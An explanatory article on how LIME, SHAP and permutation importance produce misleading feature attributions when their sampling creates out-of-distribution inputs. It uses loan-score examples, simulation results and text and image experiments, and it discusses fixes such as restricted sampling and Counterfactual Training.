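# How post-hoc explanations fail: out-of-distribution sampling and deliberate manipulation of LIME, SHAP and related methods

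## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering the input

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. People use these explanations because many models are too complicated to read directly. A linear model has one coefficient per feature (an input variable such as income or age), which shows how that feature affects the output. Neural networks and models that add up hundreds of decision trees don't have a single coefficient for each feature. The usual substitute is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number measuring how much it contributed to a single prediction.

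The two best-known tools of this kind are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017. In their standard forms, both are perturbation explainers, which run the model on altered versions of the input, record how the output changes, and compute attributions from those changes.

Developers use LIME and SHAP to find mistakes in their models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern in this collection that would not carry over to other text.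 *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists regulatory audit and scientific discovery as further uses.

Lenders and insurers also have legal and supervisory reasons to explain their models' predictions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, trace part of the demand to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant a notice of the reasons. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the firms already using AI applied some explainability method and 64% used SHAP. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, report guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors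 under which an insurer might deploy a complex model only together with a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, "with recognition of the limitations of such techniques".

None of these people needs to see inside the model. Both packages require a prediction function, meaning anything that accepts rows of data and returns scores. Ribeiro and colleagues call such an explainer model-agnostic. A third of the AI applications in the Bank of England survey came from outside suppliers, and a bank that rents its model can still submit records and read the scores, as can an auditor. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical arrangement, in which the model's owner gives customers and regulators black-box access and they run the explainer themselves. The explanation then depends entirely on which inputs the model is given.

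### LIME: a straight line through altered copies

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of similar pixels in an image, or the columns of a table, and then makes altered copies. For a text or an image, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones, then deletes the other words or turns the other patches grey. Tables need a different rule because most models can't process a row with missing values. According to the LIME documentation, LIME draws each numeric value from a normal distribution with the column's spread in the training data, centred by default on the column's mean, and draws each categorical value according to its frequency in the training data. With this default, the altered copies of an unusually rich applicant have incomes scattered around the average rather than around hers.

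Next the program runs f on every copy, 5,000 of them by default for a table, and stores the outputs. Each copy z receives a weight that depends on its distance D from the original:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance zero has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

The last step fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the stored outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as a minimisation:

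ξ(x) = argmin over g of { L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) }

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the copy written as a row of ones (parts kept) and zeros (parts dropped), and z is the same copy in the form that f accepts. L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g over all copies, with copies nearer x weighted more heavily. Ω is a penalty on complexity. In the 2016 paper it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so the explanation, which consists of g's coefficients, has at most K numbers. An exact search for the best K features would take too long, so the program first selects K promising ones and then fits their coefficients. By default, the package uses ten features and ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero.

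Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of their method. If f bends sharply even close to x, no straight line will fit it. The parts being altered may also be unable to capture what f responds to. For example, keeping or greying out patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone is everywhere in the picture. They suggested that users check how well g fits f, and the package returns an R² score for this. But the score compares g with f on the altered copies, so it can be excellent even when g poorly describes how f treats real records.

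### SHAP: dividing the output among the features

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players produce a total together, and somebody has to divide it among them. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the profit v(S) is known for every possible group S of employees. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives player i the share

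φᵢ = Σ { |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! } · { v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) }

where d is the number of players and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i: the profit when i joins the group minus the profit without i. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a simple reading. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order; the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S are already there when i walks in. With three players, the empty group has weight 1/3, each of the two one-person groups has weight 1/6, and the group of both others has weight 1/3, which makes 1 in all. So φᵢ is the average amount by which i raises the total on arrival.

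The rule is appealing because Shapley proved that it is the only one that divides the whole total, gives equal shares to interchangeable players, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, and adds each player's shares when two games are combined. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) extends a similar uniqueness result to feature attributions, with features as the players and the model's output as the total. The result determines how to divide a total once v(S) is fixed for every group S, but it leaves the choice of v open. It therefore doesn't settle which attribution is correct, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

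That choice is hard because a model is not a company. An employee can stay at home, but f needs a value for every feature before it returns anything. The value function is the rule that fills this gap: it fixes what the model "outputs" when only the features in S are known. SHAP's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, takes a set of reference records, the background data, and proceeds as follows. Keep the applicant's own values for the features in S. Copy the values of all other features from a background record. Run the model on the resulting row, do the same with every background record, and average the outputs. In symbols,

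v(S) = E{ f(x_S, X_rest) }

where x_S stands for the values kept and X_rest for the values that come from the background data. This is the marginal value function. The SHAP documentation suggests the whole training set as background for small problems, and for larger ones a single reference record or a handful of cluster centres.

The replacement values do not depend on the kept values. According to *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), this procedure breaks dependencies between features and can create implausible data points. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional value function, which would draw missing values that suit the kept ones. Because that function is hard to compute, they openly replace it with the marginal one, assuming that features are independent.

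Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) have since defended the shortcut on principle in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that to learn what an input does to a program, one should set that input by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what the marginal rule does. On this view, the inputs cause the output inside the computer, and the relationships between features in the outside world are irrelevant. The argument is good if the question is how f computes its output, but it is less clear that an auditor is asking that question.

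Not every SHAP tool works this way. Tree SHAP, the fast version for tree ensembles, uses background data if the user supplies them. Otherwise, according to the SHAP documentation, it uses counts of how many training records went down each branch.

Whatever the value function, the attributions obey a sum rule:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − v(∅)

The term v(∅) is the baseline, the model's average output on the background data when no feature of x is kept. The rule holds because, whatever order the features arrive in, the successive changes add up to the difference between f(x) and the baseline, and so does their average over all orders. Users find this reassuring because every part of the score is accounted for. But the total depends only on the baseline and f(x), so it is correct whatever the model returns for the mixtures in between.

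Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values solve LIME's minimisation problem if the penalty Ω is zero and a copy that keeps k of the d features gets the weight (d − 1) / (C(d,k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. Kernel SHAP uses this weighting. With ten features, a copy that keeps one of them has the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. Kernel SHAP therefore gives some of its heaviest weights to copies in which nearly all the values come from another person's data, whereas LIME gives less weight to copies that are far from the original.

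Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for all 2^d groups of features, which is more than a million groups for twenty features. Kernel SHAP therefore uses only a sample of the groups, with a default budget of 2,048 evaluations plus two per feature.

### A loan score with two features

A hypothetical lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1 using two yes/no features: whether they have a permanent job and whether they receive a monthly salary. An applicant who has both gets a score of 0.9. The background data consist of a single reference record that has neither and scores 0.2. To explain the 0.9, SHAP needs four model outputs.

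| Permanent job | Monthly salary | Score | Origin of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | the applicant |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | her job, the reference record's salary |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | the reference record's job, her salary |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | the reference record |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight one half. Adding the job first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6, and adding it second raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9. Both steps are 0.4, so the job's attribution is 0.4. Adding the salary raises the score by 0.3 whether it comes first (0.2 to 0.5) or second (0.6 to 0.9), so its attribution is 0.3. The two attributions add up to 0.7, which is 0.9 minus the baseline of 0.2. LIME would give the same attributions here if it fitted a linear model to the same four scores without a penalty, because the scores exactly follow the formula 0.2 + 0.4 × job + 0.3 × salary.

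Two of the four queries describe invented applicants, which the explainer assembled from the values of two different records. This need not matter if the lender's files contained many salaried people without permanent jobs and many people with permanent jobs but no monthly salary, because the model would have had real cases to learn from. But suppose the two features always go together in these files. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use a two-feature example with the same structure in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to show why this is a problem.

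The training distribution describes which combinations of values occur in the data a model learned from, and how often. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from that distribution. A permanent job without a salary is OOD for this lender, although each value is common separately. The data manifold expresses the same idea geometrically. If every possible input is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the manifold is the part of that space that real data occupy. Points inside it are on-manifold, and all others are off-manifold. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of coloured pixels. The lender's input space has four points, two of which are on the manifold.

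Training pushes a model's outputs towards the right answers on the training records, but it does not constrain the outputs where there are no records. A second model could also give 0.9 to applicants with both features and 0.2 to applicants with neither, but give 0.2 to a permanent job without a salary and 0.9 to a salary without a permanent job. The same arithmetic now attributes 0 to the job and 0.7 to the salary, which still add up to 0.7. Both models give the same score to every applicant in the lender's files, so no test on those files could tell them apart. Yet the job counts for more than the salary in the first model's explanation and for nothing in the second's.

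Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that both explanations are accurate, since the second model does ignore the job when someone sets the inputs by hand. But an applicant who wants to know how the lender treats people like her learns instead about two people who do not exist. The model's owner can also choose what scores those two people get, and Slack and colleagues used that freedom to hide a biased classifier from LIME and SHAP.

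## How sampling creates inputs the model never saw

The standard sampling rules for tables routinely create impossible records because they fill in some columns without checking whether the new values fit the rest of the record.

### Noise, splices and shuffled columns

LIME's rule breaks the most relationships because it draws every column separately, so the altered copies keep none of the correlations in the data. For example, income and rent might have a correlation of 0.9. If each is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or 0.45, in the real data and √2, or 1.41, in LIME's copies. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the gap exceeds 1.34 in either direction in about one real record in 370 and about one altered copy in three.

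SHAP builds each sampled input by keeping some values from the record being explained and taking the rest from a single background record. Values from the same record fit one another, but the kept values may not fit the replacements. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from US census data in which the person being explained supplies "never married" as marital status and the background record supplies "husband" as relationship. Both answers are common, but nobody gives them together. When the explainer used such combinations, a neural network trained on these data to predict income appeared to depend more on marital status than on relationship. The two features scored equally under conditional sampling, where the replacement values have to fit the kept ones.

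Spliced inputs are easier to recognise in pictures. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) kept some pixels of a handwritten digit and filled in the rest from randomly chosen digits, as SHAP would. The five images they print are jumbles of two digits, unlike anything in the training set.

Permutation importance is older than both LIME and SHAP. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It scores a feature for the model as a whole rather than for one prediction. The program shuffles one column among the rows, runs the model again and measures how much the error grows:

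VIⱼ = Σ { L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with column j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) }

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for record i and L measures the error of a prediction. Shuffling column j breaks only its relationships with the other columns, but that is enough to create impossible records. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that if a table contains gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the program evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

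SHAP and permutation importance only use values that occur somewhere in the data, so each column of the inputs they generate looks normal when checked on its own.

### A score that no applicant receives

In the loan example, changing the score of one invented applicant is enough to reverse the ranking of the two features. Suppose another training run gives the applicant with a salary but no permanent job a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the other three scores stay the same.

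| Permanent job | Monthly salary | First model | Second model | Occurs in the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |

Adding the job first still raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6. Adding it second now raises the score only from 0.8 to 0.9, so the job's attribution falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The salary adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its attribution rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The salary now ranks as the more important feature, although the lender treats every real applicant as before.

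Writing a for the score of a job without a salary and b for the score of a salary without a job shows how far this can go:

φ(job) = 0.35 + (a − b)/2

φ(salary) = 0.35 − (a − b)/2

Real applicants' scores determine the total of 0.7, but how it is divided depends only on a and b, the scores of two people who never apply. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the job's attribution could be anything from −0.15 to 0.85. LIME would not help, because an unweighted linear fit to the second model's four scores also gives 0.25 and 0.45, with an R² of 0.92, which most users would accept as a good fit.

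Frye and colleagues generalize the point. In the lender's files, job minus salary is always zero, so one can add any multiple of (job − salary) to the model without changing the real scores. Each exact relationship between columns allows another family of models that agree on all real data but receive different explanations from SHAP. Columns in real tables are seldom related this exactly, though, and we can't tell from this example how often explanations go wrong when the relationships are looser.

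### Outliers made by splicing

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most real predictions, so Frye and colleagues generated data where they knew it. Each data set had 10,000 records with 20 numeric features, and each record was based on a hidden coin toss, 0 or 1. In 99% of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the coin. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier is therefore odd only because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen.

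The researchers trained an isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, on each data set. It identified the outliers with 100% accuracy at every noise level, from a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.15. They then computed Shapley values for the outliers and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. With SHAP's marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at 0.15. Conditional sampling produced far fewer wrong explanations at every noise level. In one example, marginal sampling ranked the seventh feature, which was normal, above the second, fourth and fifth.

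SHAP can attribute an anomaly to a feature that didn't cause it. For example, an outlier might have its first five features near 0 and its other fifteen near 1. When SHAP evaluates the group that contains only feature 7, it keeps that feature's value and copies the other nineteen from a random record. Half the time, that record's coin flip was 0, so the combined input has one value near 1 and nineteen near 0, a combination that no normal record contains. If the forest flags this input, SHAP credits feature 7 with an anomaly that the splicing created.

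The forest's outputs fit this account. Frye and colleagues compared its outputs on real records with those on the explainer's queries. For groups that contained none of the first five features, conditional sampling produced outputs that matched those on real data, while marginal sampling produced a very different distribution that included artificial outliers created by splicing. For groups that contained the first five features, the outputs under marginal sampling again differed sharply from those on actual outliers.

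An explanation failed if it misplaced even one feature. A random ranking would pass only once in 15,504 attempts, so even the worst error rate is much better than chance. All 20 features also depended on a single coin flip, which is a tighter dependence than most tables have, and the researchers could sample from the exact conditional distributions because they had defined them. The error rates therefore don't carry over to a bank's data, but the mechanism requires only correlated columns and a model whose output changes when the correlation breaks.

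### Why models go wrong where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch had already traced similar errors in permutation importance to extrapolation, meaning prediction in regions with little or no training data. What a model returns there depends mostly on how its learning method happens to fill empty space. To measure the effect, they simulated an outcome with known coefficients:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

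Hooker and Mentch trained a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network on 2,000 simulated records and averaged the permutation importance rankings over 50 simulations. Every feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coefficients used to generate the data gave the true order of importance. When the features were independent, permutation importance recovered this order for all three models. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them too high for the forest and the network. It placed them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear regression was still correct.

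Correlated features caused large errors only when the model was flexible. A linear model extrapolates in a straight line, and in this simulation the true relationship was also linear. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak and reduced it when it was strong.

A smaller simulation shows what happens inside a forest. In it, y depended only on x₁, and the irrelevant feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. On a plot of x₁ against x₂, the real records lie along the diagonal, while the shuffled ones fill the whole square, including the corner where x₁ is large and x₂ is small. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training records in the same box. This corner has no training records, so a box that covers it must extend to the diagonal. In some trees the box includes records where both features are large, and in others it includes records where both are small. Trees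 of the second kind predict a low y despite the large x₁. The forest's average prediction therefore changes with x₂, which makes the irrelevant feature look important.

Hooker and Mentch found a different problem with neural networks. They trained 100 networks, whose predictions varied much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal, so an importance score that relies on the corners depends partly on chance.

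LIME can also create unrealistic inputs, although some researchers thought it avoided the problem by studying the model close to a real record. By default, LIME for tables scatters altered copies of the record across the whole range of each column and relies on distance weights to reduce the influence of the remote ones. Even a copy close to the original may be unrealistic. When columns are strongly correlated, real data occupy a thin strip of the input space, and a small change to one column can move a copy outside it.

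### Restricted sampling and its costs

The natural fix is to draw replacement values that fit the rest of the record. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revision of the earlier paper, argue that every such fix needs at least one more model. This can be a model of how the feature depends on the other columns, or a copy of the predictor retrained without the feature's information. They recommend using both.

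Retraining alone is not always enough. Hooker and colleagues added noise columns that were correlated with the real features but added no information about the outcome. They then used a statistical test that should flag such columns as important about 5% of the time. When they shuffled columns and retrained the models, the test flagged noise columns much more often than that in many settings, especially when there were many of them. The rate stayed close to 5% when the replacement values preserved the correlations.

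Borgonovo and colleagues propose three restricted methods that leave the original predictor untouched. The main one has four steps:

1. Convert every column to normal scores, so that each value becomes the point with the same rank on a standard bell curve.
2. Predict the scores of the chosen column from all the other columns with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle only the residuals, the part of each score that the regression failed to predict.
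4. Add the shuffled residuals to the predictions and convert the results back to the original units.

An older method shuffles residuals without first converting the columns to normal scores, and some of its points still fall outside the data. The new method only changes a value's rank within its column, so every value stays within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning the columns are jointly normal after the conversion.

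The second method replaces the shuffling with knockoffs, synthetic columns that imitate how the original column relates to the others. The third builds on accumulated local effects (ALE), which moves a value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it.

In a rerun of the ten-feature simulation, the first two methods came close to the true importance values for the linear regression and the neural network, with more scatter for the random forest. ALE did less well. One of its two indices got both the values and the ranking wrong, and the other scored x₁ and x₂ as if they were uncorrelated.

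The effect on real data can be large. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the Boston Housing data, which have 506 entries, 13 features and house values in thousands of dollars. The most accurate was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, with a test R² of 0.92. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots raised the model's squared error by about 220. House values have a variance of 84, so the model did much worse than guessing the average value for every house. The feature's importance fell from about 220 to 54 with the knockoff method and to 0.72 with the residual method.

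SHAP had a similar problem with the same regression. For house 63, worth 8.8 and predicted at 6.0, it gave the property tax rate an attribution of 448. If SHAP's baseline was near the average house value of 22.5, the attributions had to add up to about −16.5, so the other twelve features must have contributed about −465 between them. The attributions satisfied the sum rule but were individually useless. For one of the spliced records used to compute them, the regression predicted a value of −1,000, or minus a million dollars.

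The neural network and the random forest were affected much less overall, though unrestricted shuffling still made highway access look about four times as important to the network as the residual method did. The forest was affected least, plausibly because it averages prices from its training data and so cannot predict a negative one. The regression with the best test accuracy had the worst explanations, because accuracy on real houses doesn't show how a model behaves on houses made by combining the features of different ones.

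Restricted sampling has drawbacks besides the additional regression for every column. The guarantee depends on the Gaussian copula, and ranking the values in a column makes little sense for marital status, which has no natural order. The ALE indices change with the width of the intervals. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes another problem with conditional permutation, an older method that shuffles a column only among similar records. With many features, few records are similar in every respect, so the groups have to be broad and the shuffled values may again not fit the rest of the record.

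Restriction also changes the meaning of the score, which now measures what a feature contributes beyond what the other columns already supply. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct restricted importance of x₁ is 0.167 when the features are independent and 0.033 when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, although the coefficient of x₁ is 1 in both cases. In the lender's files, the job and the salary always go together, so each would score zero, even though applicants with both get 0.9 and applicants with neither get 0.2. Dropping both columns because of those scores would badly damage the model.

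### When unusual queries are legitimate

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with an example. A program takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. For a record with two 1s, marginal sampling attributes 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, conditional sampling attributes 0.25 to each, which gives x₂ credit even though the program never uses it.

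Their experiments are weaker evidence than the example. They compared the two kinds of Shapley value on linear models and found marginal sampling more accurate. But they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal sampling computes for a linear model. Hooker and Mentch found no extrapolation error for linear models, so these experiments also could not have exposed that problem.

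Hooker and colleagues distinguish two uses of importance scores. In what they call a model audit, the model is fixed and the score summarises its behaviour. In statistical inference, the model estimates a relationship in the world, and the score is supposed to describe that relationship. Extrapolation biases scores used for inference. For audits, they think the right measure depends on the application.

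The defence of marginal sampling is therefore sound for a developer who wants to know which inputs a program responds to. It also holds when the model will receive strange inputs in use, for instance because applicants fill in forms inconsistently or the lender starts serving people whose jobs and salaries don't go together. A future applicant with a salary but no permanent job could then receive the score of 0.8.

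Marginal sampling fails when people read the attributions as an account of how the model behaves on the inputs it receives in practice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) takes the view that extrapolation is a real drawback, and conditional values are the relevant ones, if the question is which features carry information about the prediction in the population that generated the data. An auditor may need both marginal and conditional values, because a model can make no direct use of a sensitive feature and still reproduce its effect through correlated columns.

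Neither rule is correct in itself. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats the choice as dependent on what the user wants to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious drawbacks with both, since conditional values require a model of how the features relate and marginal values require OOD queries. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey advise reporting marginal Tree SHAP values by default and discussing conditional ones where the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. The lender's two columns are related in this way, so on this advice its report should discuss both kinds of value.

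## What deleting words or pixels does to an explanation

Explainers for tables can take replacement values from other records, though the resulting combination can be implausible. Explainers for text and images usually delete words or paint over patches, so a model trained on complete sentences or photographs has to make predictions from fragments. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied how this affects explanations of text classifiers. Their study involves no attacker, only ordinarily trained models and unintended distortions.

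The replacement function is the rule for what takes the place of a deleted word, pixel or feature, such as a placeholder, a string of zeros or a black patch. The choice of rule can determine which words appear important in an explanation.

### Scoring an explanation by deletion

In this study, an explanation is a list of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that supposedly mattered most to a prediction. Two common scores test such a list by running the model again on altered text:

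Sufficiency = f(x)_ŷ − f(x with only the listed tokens kept)_ŷ

Comprehensiveness = f(x)_ŷ − f(x with the listed tokens removed)_ŷ

Here ŷ is the class the model predicts for the complete text, and f(·)_ŷ is the probability it gives that class. If the list is good, the listed tokens alone should preserve the model's confidence in ŷ, so lower sufficiency values are better. Removing those tokens should sharply reduce that confidence, so higher comprehensiveness values are better. Hase and colleagues averaged sufficiency across trials that kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and comprehensiveness across trials that removed the same percentages.

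Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model gives a 0.78 probability of being positive. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the probability to 0.72, so the sufficiency of this two-word list, measured as the drop in probability, is 0.06. Replacing the other words with words from unrelated reviews lowers the probability to 0.61, so the same list has a sufficiency of 0.17.

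Out-of-distribution text can therefore do damage twice, once when LIME or a similar method produces the explanation and again when somebody tests it.

### One word, two training runs

Hase and colleagues argue that deletion makes explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned if people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another. Hase and colleagues suggest that when people hear a word was important to a prediction, they expect this to reflect what the model learned about that word from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, however, the output depends heavily on two things that readers of an explanation don't want to learn about: the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the model prior, meaning the tendencies that come from the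 model's design and settings.

Their example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. It is a version of BERT, a language model that Google trained to guess hidden words, and it was then trained further on a sentiment dictionary. The replacement function swaps a word for MASK, the placeholder that BERT uses for hidden words. Removing the only word in the input always leaves a lone MASK, which never occurs in the dictionary.

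Suppose two training runs differ only in their seed, and both models give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. When the input is a single MASK token, the first model returns 0.90 and the second returns 0.20.

| | "good" | MASK | Importance of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Second seed | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Two sentiment models could agree on every word in the dictionary, yet replacing "good" with MASK can make the word look almost irrelevant to one and decisive to the other. It is especially odd for "good" to look irrelevant when it is the entire input. BERT processed MASK tokens during its original training, but that training didn't teach it whether a MASK is positive or negative.

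As with the two loan models, both numbers accurately describe what each program does. Hase and colleagues object that readers take the numbers to mean something else, but they did not test this claim with readers. They also left the question of how the seed and the prior influence explanations to future work. Still, a loan applicant or a content moderator would be unlikely to want an explanation that depends on a random seed.

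### Five ways to remove a word

Some replacement functions produce inputs less like a model's training data than others do. To compare five of them, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, with different random seeds for each of two tasks. The tasks were SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and SNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Any removal loses information, but every function removed the same share, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model.

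| Replacement function | What happens to a removed token | Result with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Mask | The network ignores it, and the other tokens keep their positions | One of the two best |
| MASK Token | The placeholder takes its place | One of the two best |
| Slice Out | The remaining text closes up around the gap | Up to 4.72 points behind Attention Mask for RoBERTa on SST-2 |
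| Zero Vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent the token | Up to 10.45 points behind MASK Token for BERT on SST-2 |
| Marginalize | A language model fills the gap in ten ways, and the program combines the predictions | Regularly more than 10 points behind the best |

LIME for text commonly uses Slice Out, which was not among the best methods. Marginalize did poorly, which is more surprising because filling gaps with plausible words should produce the most natural text.

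Two problems limit what this result shows. For the other four functions, the researchers altered each text with ten different random selections and took a majority vote of the predictions, but Marginalize was so slow that they used only one selection. With 80% of the tokens removed, any given token survives in at least one of ten selections 89% of the time, so the vote drew on most of the text while Marginalize had a fifth of it. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how strange the altered texts are. If the missing word in "the film was ___" was "dreadful" and the language model supplies "wonderful", a classifier that answers "positive" has classified a normal sentence correctly, but its answer counts as an error. The experiment does show that filling gaps with fluent text introduces new evidence, which matters for the later methods that depend on such filling.

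Images have the same problem. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on them. As they blacked out more patches, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original object.

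This behaviour also affects LIME's explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the lists from different colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so researchers can leave patches out instead of filling them with a colour. Its predictions stayed stable or changed to related classes, even with large parts of the image missing.

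### Training the model on fragments

If fragments are a problem because they are absent from the training data, one can add them. Hase and colleagues call this Counterfactual Training:

1. Take a normal batch of labelled texts.
2. For each text, randomly choose to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
3. Pick the tokens to keep at random and apply the replacement function to the rest.
4. Add the altered copy to the batch with the original label, and train on both versions.
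5. Use the same replacement function later to produce and score explanations.

The altered copies keep their original label, even when removing "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning. The argument for this is that a well-trained model will learn that some evidence is missing and become less confident. Ideally, the altered copies would come from the explanation method rather than from random choices, but this could require up to a thousand times as many model runs during training.

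The method lowers accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six data sets. On altered SNLI texts, it raised BERT's accuracy by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between replacement functions. When 80% of the tokens were missing, Attention Mask and Zero Vector differed by only 2.23 points. Jain and colleagues found much the same for images. ResNet-50 changed its predictions less readily when they had removed half the patches at random during training.

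*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to predict what happens when an input changes, and to use only changes that the model's training covered. Most explanations of existing models fail the second requirement, regardless of their content.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that Counterfactual Training is not guaranteed to remove all influence of the seed and the prior. Also, only whoever trains the model can use it. An auditor with black-box access can't, and a bank that wants to explain a rented model would have to persuade the supplier to retrain it.

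### What deletion scores measure

Counterfactual Training often made explanations look worse. Hase and colleagues compared several ways of finding important tokens, allowing each the same number of model runs per explanation, typically 1,000. One method, random search, draws random lists of tokens, scores each list and keeps the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of its explanations fell from 55.78 points for ordinary models to 31.62 for models given Counterfactual Training. On SNLI, their sufficiency worsened by 16.92 points.

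Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to reach with ordinary models because some odd fragment will usually push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. A high comprehensiveness score may then mean only that the search found a fragment that distorts the model's output. Part of the drop could also be genuine, because a model trained on fragments may learn to use more of the words, which makes removing a few matter less. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, better explanation scores are not a good reason to prefer the ordinary model.

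Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. This doesn't prove that LIME is worse than guessing, because random search had an advantage. It used all its runs to optimize the score being compared, whereas LIME used nearly all of its runs to fit a linear model and had its list scored only at the end. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, beating random search on three of five data sets for ordinary models and four of five for retrained ones.

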